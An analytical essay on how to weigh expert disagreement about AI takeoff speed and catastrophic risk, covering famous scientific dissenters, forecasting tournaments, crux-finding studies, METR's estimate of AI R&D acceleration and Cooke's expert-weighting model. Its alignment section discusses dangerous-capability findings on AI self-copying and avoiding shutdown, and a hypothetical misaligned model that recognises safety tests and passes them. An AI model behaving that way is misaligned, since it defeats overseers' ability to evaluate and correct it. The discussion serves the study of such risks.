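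The database also can't provide an error rate. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so all fifteen predictions that had come due by then were bound to be wrong, and a prediction of 2040 could not yet be judged. Published predictions may not represent the field either. When the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed others in his field in the 1970s, most correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but the database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

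All fifteen failed forecasts were too optimistic, whereas most forecasts of AI progress since 2022 have been too cautious. Errors in both directions are a reason to doubt anyone's precise date for human-level AI, but they don't show whether that date is too early or too late.

### Four famous dissenters

Arguments about lone dissenters usually rely on a few well-known stories. In 1912, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. They did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, about thirty years after his death, when magnetic patterns in the sea floor showed that it was spreading.

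Wegener was right, against the majority, that continents move, but he was wrong about what moves them, and his estimate of how fast Europe and North America were separating was about a hundred times too high. A reader in 1930 who trusted him completely would have accepted both errors. Someone can likewise be right that AI will be dangerous and still estimate the timing or probability poorly.

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren succeeded more quickly. In the early 1980s, the two Australian doctors argued that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers, which their colleagues generally blamed on acid and stress. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium in 1984, and his stomach became inflamed. The more important evidence came from trials in which antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning. An expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and the two men won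 a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Peter Duesberg had better credentials than any of these three when he began dissenting. He was a Berkeley professor and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, known for his work on a cancer-causing gene in a retrovirus. In 1987, he began arguing that HIV, also a retrovirus, was harmless and did not cause AIDS. AIDS deaths fell sharply in the mid-1990s when patients began taking combinations of drugs that attack HIV, which is hard to explain if the virus is harmless. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took Duesberg's side seriously and delayed treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

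Linus Pauling had won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace before he claimed in 1970 that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds, and later that they help people with cancer live longer. Randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for cancer patients, and other trials found that regular vitamin C doesn't stop most people catching colds, though it shortens them slightly. Pauling was also wrong when he defended the orthodox view that quasicrystals, an unusual arrangement of atoms, did not exist. Dan Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering them.

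In these cases, the dissenters who were right had less standing than those who were wrong. Wegener was an outsider to geology, Marshall was still in training and Warren was a hospital pathologist. They are poor examples of a credentialed minority, though people often cite them to defend one. Four cases picked for their fame can't show that eminent dissenters do worse than obscure ones, but Duesberg's case shows that even closely relevant expertise doesn't prevent a serious and lasting mistake.

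### The dissenters nobody remembers

We can't estimate a success rate from these stories, because successful dissenters are much easier to remember. Wegener is in school textbooks because he was right, and a geologist of his time whose equally unpopular theory failed is probably in none. A few failed dissenters stay famous, usually because they were already eminent or did great harm, but most give up, retire or move to another subject.

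A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that over fifty years, credentialed scientists in some field challenge its majority view 200 times and are right ten times. Historians and journalists later write about nine of the ten successes but only six of the 190 failures.

| Invented count | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases people remember | 9 | 6 | 60% |
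| All cases | 10 | 190 | 5% |

A reader who knew only the stories would think that most dissenters were right, when 95% were wrong. In general,

remembered odds = true odds × (chance of remembering a success ÷ chance of remembering a failure)

In this example, successes are 28.5 times as likely as failures to be remembered. A remembered success rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of 13% if successes were ten times as likely to be remembered, and 33% if they were three times as likely. Nobody knows this ratio for any real field, so we couldn't work out the true rate even from a complete list of famous cases.

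There is also a smaller bias in the other direction. When a dissenter persuades colleagues within a year or two, there is no long struggle to write about, and people soon forget that the view was unusual. Probably nobody will write about the AI researchers whose timelines looked short in 2022 and ordinary in 2023. Fields where opinion changes quickly may have many such successes. But readers can safely ignore "they laughed at Wegener" from either side of the AI dispute, because people also laughed at many scientists who were wrong.

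### Counting credentials on both sides

Another approach is to measure the credentials of people on each side rather than rely on individual stories, as *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) did for 1,372 researchers. It counted researchers as convinced if they had signed statements supporting action on climate change or contributed to the scientific volume of a report by the UN's climate panel, and as unconvinced if they had signed statements doubting that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming. The unconvinced share fell steeply as the standard of expertise rose, according to figures from the paper and from Scientific American's *Experto Crede*.

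| Researchers | Share unconvinced |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 34% |
| At least 20 climate papers | 10% |
| The 200 with the most climate papers | 2.5% |
| The 50 with the most climate papers | 2% |

The 34% reflects how the team collected names, so it doesn't measure how scientists were divided. Critics raised a similar problem with the rest of the comparison. The UN panel recruits people who publish on climate, so including its authors makes the convinced group look prolific. Anderegg and colleagues replied that the results were similar when they counted only people who had signed statements.

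Other critics said that journals were rejecting doubters' work. If so, the two groups should have had similar training, but about 30% of a sample of the unconvinced had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5% of mainstream climate researchers. Most of the doubters were therefore not a credentialed minority in climate science. The study counted papers and citations, not correct predictions, so it can't show how often such a minority is right. The case for human-caused warming rests on physics and measurements.

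The two sides were more evenly matched in the dispute over pandemic policy. In October 2020, the Great Barrington Declaration proposed protecting vulnerable people while letting others live normally. The John Snow Memorandum called this unworkable. Ioannidis's 2022 paper, *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, found that 21 of the declaration's 47 original signatories (about 45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (about 44%) were among roughly the most cited 2% of scientists in their fields. The memorandum's signatories had a median of 31,600 Twitter followers, compared with zero for the declaration's, and Ioannidis argued that this had helped to make the declaration look like a fringe view.

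Ioannidis was himself a prominent critic of lockdowns. In a medical blog post, *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian and critics of the Great Barrington*, Orac (2022) objected that Ioannidis had treated a satirical index as a serious measure. The index compares a scientist's followers with their citations, and its inventor meant it to mock the obsession with such metrics. This objection doesn't affect the citation counts, but they have other weaknesses. The organisers chose the original signatories, so counting their citations can't show how many scientists agreed with either document. Many of the declaration's most cited supporters worked on subjects far from infectious disease, such as geography, philosophy and meteorology.

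The two groups were equally eminent, but one may still have been closer to the truth. The documents also recommended policies, so the signatories may have disagreed partly about how to weigh deaths from the virus against harm from restrictions, and citation counts can't settle that question. The AI dispute is more like this dispute than the climate one, because the most cited AI researchers are about as worried as the rest of their field, and the winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree with one another.

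### Which past disputes resemble the AI ones?

A base rate is useful only if the past cases resemble the present one. Statisticians call the chosen set of cases a reference class, and people in the AI dispute tend to choose one that favours their side. Alarmed people may list scientific warnings that governments ignored, while dismissive people may list failed predictions of doom.

Dissenters have a very poor record on questions like the causes of AIDS and climate change, but AI disputes are not of that kind. *Who Speaks for Science?*, drawing on the historian Naomi Oreskes, suggests that outsiders should trust a claim when experts in the relevant fields agree on it and are diverse enough to correct one another's biases. AI researchers had no consensus on takeoff when AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023. It is also unclear which fields are relevant, since takeoff speed depends on economics and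 politics as well as machine learning. Comparing Yudkowsky or LeCun to Duesberg is therefore not a good reason to dismiss Yudkowsky's alarm or LeCun's lack of it.

The size of the minority matters too. Armstrong and Sotala argue that when only a few experts hold a view, an outsider may be justified in treating it as a mistake. But when many experts hold each of several views, their training evidently doesn't lead them to one answer, and an outsider should trust all of them less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* supports this, reporting that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk.

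Medical reversals are a better match for some claims about alignment. Doctors recommended compression stockings because the mechanism made sense and the stockings had seemed to work on other patients. Developers who expect today's alignment methods to work on much more capable systems are also extending a result to cases they haven't tested. The reversal rates show that such extensions often fail, even in a mature science with careful trials. But they don't give the probability that alignment methods will fail, because AI models differ from patients and doubts about treatments aren't a random sample of all doubts.

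The debate over takeoff speed has more in common with geology in the 1920s or epidemiology in October 2020. In both fields, theory was incomplete, new evidence could change the picture, and able people disagreed. Nobody has systematically counted how such disputes ended, so we don't know how often the minority wins. An estimate based on the climate and AIDS disputes would be too low, because decades of evidence had settled the main question before most of the dissent. Using famous vindications like Wegener's would push the estimate too high. The eventual answer in Wegener's case also differed from what either side had proposed.

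The best reference class may depend on what progress requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind" (steady work and money) from "insight" (a new idea). People predict grind fairly well, since many small efforts average out, but they can rarely say when an insight will come. In 2012 they gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, noting that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. Past technology trends are a reasonable reference class if a takeoff needs only more computing power and engineering, but they could be badly misleading if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

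A single expert's claims can therefore belong to different classes. LeCun's view that language models will not reach human-level intelligence is a technology forecast, and such forecasts have sometimes been too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. His view that engineers will gradually make advanced AI safe is closer to a doctor's confidence in a treatment that has worked only on milder cases.

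## Does short-run accuracy carry over to takeoff speed and alignment?

Forecasters built their track records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record on takeoff speed or on controlling systems far more capable than people. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to threats to human survival, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies for the outcome are hard to find.

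Short-run accuracy could still carry over in two ways. The forecaster might have a general skill, such as avoiding overconfidence, that helps with distant events as well as near ones. Or they might use the same model of the world for both, as astronomers use one theory to predict next year's eclipses and those in 2130.

Short-run accuracy could carry over to takeoff speed and alignment through general forecasting skill or through a model of AI that informs both kinds of forecast, but we can't assume that either applies. In the IARPA tournaments, people's accuracy in one half of a season correlated with their accuracy in the other half at roughly 0.4 to 0.6. If the correlation between accuracy about next year and accuracy about 2100 were only 0.1, we should expect the top 2% of short-run forecasters to be around the 59th percentile on the long-run questions. A model that produces good short-run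 forecasts also may not answer the long-run questions. Kokotajlo's assumption that language models would keep improving led to good forecasts of chatbots and agents, but we can't infer from it how a system far beyond human ability would behave.

### The risk estimates for 2100

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked for estimates of long-run risks as well as short-run forecasts. Hadshar gives the median estimates of the risks from AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

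| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Years without a catastrophe will provide little evidence about which group was right. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2030, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters' probabilities will be 1.003. It will be 1.04 if none has happened by 2050, and 1.11 after a century without one.

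Knowledge of AI probably explains only part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so forecasters may have differed about how fragile civilisation is. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Readers of the announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

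The smallest probability estimates may be unreliable. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee guessed that the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants, since the experts had already thought carefully about the risks and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

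The discussions hardly brought the two sides closer, even though participants were offered money for persuading others. Karger and colleagues think people searched for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they had little fear of being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Some participants instead blamed the format, recalling hastily written notes, slow replies and teams of near-strangers. One had wanted to set up calls. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that the estimates were too high or too low.

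### Why the accurate forecasters don't settle it

After scoring 38 of the short-run questions, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various long-run risks. It reported that the correlations were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant.

The best forecasters in the tournament gave much the same estimates of AI risk as the worst, so sceptics can't say that good forecasters rejected the case for it. Alarmed people can point to the experts' better forecasts of AI test results, but those results depended largely on a single trend. They also concerned how fast AI would improve, which is a separate question from how dangerous it would be.

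The lack of correlation also doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If luck affected these scores as much as in the weaker IARPA season, a true correlation of 0.2 would have shown up as about 0.13, which is too small to detect. The participants most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions, so their short-run scores would be similar whichever group is right about 2100.

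But short-run errors can affect long-run risk estimates by changing forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. The spring 2026 forecasts by superforecasters on the LEAP panel imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Multiplying 40% by 1% gives 0.4%, nearly twice the earlier estimate, without counting any risk from AGI that arrives later. This calculation is rough because the two surveys defined AGI differently and asked different people. Still, someone who accepts the superforecasters' reasoning should probably now give a higher risk than the superforecasters did in 2022. Faster progress can't close the whole gap between the two groups, because their estimates would have been 1% and 6% even if both had been certain that AGI would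 arrive by 2070.

### Looking for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would close the gap between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of work by 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

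Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so they were responding more to the news than to the sceptics.

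Lack of effort doesn't explain why the groups kept disagreeing. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants looked for cruxes that would mostly have answers by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely it was to happen and what they would then believe about catastrophe. These estimates have to fit together:

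P(catastrophe) = P(crux) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no crux) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

In one of the institute's illustrations, a concerned person starts with an estimate of 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 25%. An event is a strong crux only if it is reasonably likely and would change someone's mind a lot.

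One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics and a negative one would reassure the concerned group, but for the median pair of participants, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The expected change is small mainly because sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely, so they mostly expected the answer to confirm what they already believed.

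Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities turned out to be weak cruxes, which greatly limits how useful the records in earlier sections are here. Forecasters have the most results on benchmarks and revenue, but neither camp thought such results should change its estimate of the risk of catastrophe much.

### The assumptions underneath

The two groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups were also fairly close on whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, widespread misery or similarly enormous harm within the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

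The groups differed over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Several sceptics considered even their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

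The Forecasting Research Institute traces part of this disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. These are rival reference classes, and a few years of AI results can't show which one fits. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

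Sceptics have good reason to be cautious about arguments with many steps. If an argument has five necessary steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is only a 33% chance that all five hold. But that is far above the sceptics' 0.12%, so they need specific reasons, beyond general doubt about long arguments, to think that some of the steps are very unlikely. The concerned group needs to show that the steps are as probable as they seem, and that its comparison between species applies to systems that people design and train.

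### Scoring forecasts by what others will say

One substitute for a track record is to score people on how well they predict other people's answers. The tournament did this for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

People who were good at predicting other people's answers were less worried about AI. Hadshar reports that the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five experts in the top fifth gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. If this skill is a sign of good judgement about distant events, these figures favour the sceptics.

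There is little reason to think that skill at predicting other people's forecasts indicates accuracy on takeoff speed or alignment. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them know one another from years of forecasting together. The two groups predicted experts equally well. This kind of scoring also tends to favour people with typical views, because many people wrongly assume that others think as they do, and that mistake barely lowers the score of someone whose opinion is typical. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. People with a correct minority view could therefore score poorly because few others share it.

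The LEAP panel uses a related method, asking people to predict how the panel will describe events after they happen. This led the institute to mistakenly report a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the forecast was that 23% of the panel would say progress had been rapid.

The share of the panel that someone expects to choose "rapid" can differ a lot from the probability they give to rapid progress. In an example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, someone expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it if progress isn't. If this person gives rapid progress a 23% chance, their best answer to the survey is 36%. An answer of 23% would mean they give it only a 4% chance. Converting the average answer into a probability therefore requires knowing how reliable respondents think the panel is. Some respondents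 also misread the question, including a superforecaster who admitted it.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count them. People may still argue in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct forecast could be impossible to score. Titotal recommends asking both questions, which would show what respondents believe and still produce a forecast that can be scored.

A panel's later agreement is a better substitute for a verified answer about takeoff than about alignment. Panel members who had lived through a takeoff would find it hard to miss. But they might all wrongly agree in 2030 that an AI system was aligned because it had behaved well so far.

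### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence on takeoff comes from inside AI laboratories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AI's effect on the pace of AI research as the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains in ability.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this conclusion.

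| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. That would mean AI had raised the pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate on the main estimate, and from about 1.1 to 1.4 times on the estimate that includes all developers.

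Research can double in pace without a takeoff. If it stays twice as fast, the next five years will bring ten years of progress at the old rate. If it is twice as fast in the first year and the pace then doubles every year, those five years will bring 62 years of progress. METR's estimate fits both cases, because it measures how fast research is going now, not whether the speed-up is growing. METR did find no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which makes the faster case more plausible. But people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to help with research, so a twofold speed-up is only modest evidence against their view.

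Alarmed readers drew further conclusions from the estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Because the range starts at 1.1, an extrapolation could give almost any date.

Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Its record is a better reason to believe it than its staff's credentials would be. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it has publicly contradicted the company. In May, METR (2026)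 wrote that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment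 for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and AI can do all of that without speeding up overall progress. The October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements, while an executive has an interest in making the company's products sound powerful. Anthropic may have gained more from AI than Google DeepMind has, or the two may have measured different things.

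Measurement is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Most of these tasks involve software and have answers a grader can check. Choosing which experiments to run is a different skill, and if it becomes the bottleneck, AI's ability to complete longer software tasks won't make research proportionally faster.

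Some people on the more cautious side have given probabilities that can be tested soon. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If someone else gives the explosion an 80% chance, the outcome will shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of four, toward whichever was more accurate. That is much stronger evidence than a century without catastrophe would provide about the tournament's risk estimates. Someone can also expect slower progress, as Erdil does, without dismissing a fast takeoff.

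### What would count as a test of alignment?

Both camps might accept a measure of research speed more readily than any existing measure of alignment. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that resolving one group's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other.

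Each camp has a reason to discount the evidence the other relies on most. Suppose an aligned model passes a safety test 99% of the time, and a misaligned model that can recognise tests passes 90% of the time. A pass then favours alignment by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, while a failure favours misalignment by a ratio of 10. A concerned person who accepts these figures can reasonably learn little from good behaviour and a lot from bad behaviour.

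A sceptic can accept that a failed test shows a fault in the model tested but doubt that it is strong evidence about later models. Engineers may find the cause and fix it, as they do with other products. On this view, a failure in an artificial test matters less than harm in ordinary use or a fault that survives repeated attempts to remove it.

Both camps accepted METR's findings about self-copying and avoiding shutdown as a partial test, but these findings concern what a system is able to do, and a system might be able to avoid shutdown but never try. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low. This hardly favours either camp, because sceptics expected present models to be safe and most of the concerned group's worry was about more capable ones.

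A more useful test would be for each side to state, before a laboratory trains a new model, the probability that a method that stopped deception in the previous model will also work on the new one without changes. Repeating this over several generations would build a track record on alignment itself and show who better predicts when alignment methods stop working. The record still wouldn't include a system far more capable than people.

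## How do formal elicitation methods weight experts?

Governments often need estimates of things nobody can yet measure, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Formal elicitation methods collect such estimates from experts and combine them. Some methods weight all experts equally. Others weight experts by how well they answer test questions, or look for signs that a minority knows something the majority doesn't.

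### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of weighting experts by performance. Analysts have used this method, called the classical model, to study nuclear safety, food poisoning and the volcano on Montserrat. It measures performance with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers do or soon will. In a US study of food-borne illness, for example, experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

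For each question, experts give three numbers that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the questions.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how analysts turn these answers into weights. They first calculate how far an expert's results differ from the expected percentages. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each part, and p₁ to p₄ are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, the mismatch is

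I = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

With M seed questions, the expert's score for calibration, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, is

1 − F(2M × I)

where F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch through bad luck. A score near 0 means that bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

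An expert can do well on this score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so analysts also measure informativeness. If r₁ to r₄ are the widths of the four parts, as shares of the whole span of values under consideration, informativeness on one question is

0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 ÷ r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 ÷ r₄)

An expert's information score is 0 if they treat every value as equally likely, and it generally rises as their range narrows. Analysts average this score over the questions and multiply the average by the expert's statistical accuracy. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. Each remaining expert's weight is their product divided by the sum of the remaining experts' products. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

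Suppose three experts each estimate ten percentages. All three give 50% as their middle figure every time and differ only in how sure they are.

| Expert | Range given | True answers in the four parts | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30% to 70% | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 79% |
| Bolder | 40% to 60% | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% |
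| Eminent and overconfident | 48% to 52% | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.58 | 0.8% |

The eminent expert's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true answers but contained only four. The ranges were by far the most informative, but that couldn't make up for such poor calibration. A calibration cut-off of 0.05 would reduce this expert's weight to zero, regardless of prizes or publications.

The gap between the other two is less reliable because it depends on only two of the ten answers. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts who score 0.83 and 0.39, although their ranges are identical and only four of their middle figures differ. They advise against reading much into differences between experts who are all reasonably well calibrated.

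Cooke's scores can also rank forecasters differently from the Brier score. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, describes two people who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using values from 5% to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The calibrated forecaster's Brier score is 0.17 and the other's is 0.08, so the second looks twice as good, because lower scores are better. Cooke considers the second forecaster wildly inaccurate, because nobody could take those probabilities at face value. But anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to predict the weather perfectly. Cooke's score is better for choosing whose stated probabilities to adopt, while the Brier score gives more credit to someone who can tell which events will happen.

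Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate on Cooke's test. Burgman's finding that status hardly predicts performance suggests that organisers couldn't have identified the accurate experts from their CVs.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on the seed questions used to set them, but this proves little because analysts chose the weights to fit those questions. It would be best to test the weights on the quantities each panel met to estimate, but the true values rarely become known in time. Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

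Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on 14 studies by removing one seed question at a time, setting the weights with the remaining questions and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do better in at least nine about 21% of the time, so the result wasn't statistically significant.

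Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but he objected to the design. Removing a question helps the experts who answered it badly, so the new weights favour them when the combined forecast is tested on that question. Cooke (2013) illustrates this in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. If analysts weight them by how well they predicted the tosses, they count equally, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast becomes 68% for heads, which leaves 32% for the missing tail. Removing a head causes the same problem in reverse.

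This objection shows that Clemen's test was too hard on performance weights, but not that they would have won a fair one. Cooke's own test split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. But each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts, so the 26 weren't independent.

The best evidence comes from later work. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with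 and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies and found that performance weights did better in 42.

The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, they had about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of equal weights on new questions but twice the informativeness, which is roughly like halving the width of the ranges. Narrower ranges help when a decision depends on the most likely values, but they could be harmful in decisions about AI risk, which may depend on an unlikely extreme that only the wider range would include.

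Cooke has an interest in the outcome, and these tests use the score his method is designed to maximise. Performance weights also did better on a different measure. Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible split of the seed questions in an earlier set of studies, producing 75 million overlapping predictions. The performance-weighted middle estimate was closer to the truth in 74% of them. But Cooke had reported an older experiment that found no significant difference on this kind of measure, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in informativeness.

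Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If the differences were luck, shuffling should hardly have changed how much the members' scores varied. The change was far larger than chance could explain, so some people were consistently better than others across a set of questions. Performance weights helped most when a panel included at least one very good expert. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, performance-weighted forecasts scored 2.1 times as high as equally weighted ones, compared with 1.2 times when it was lower.

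### What agreement within a panel reveals

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 seed questions, and found that agreement among a panel's experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

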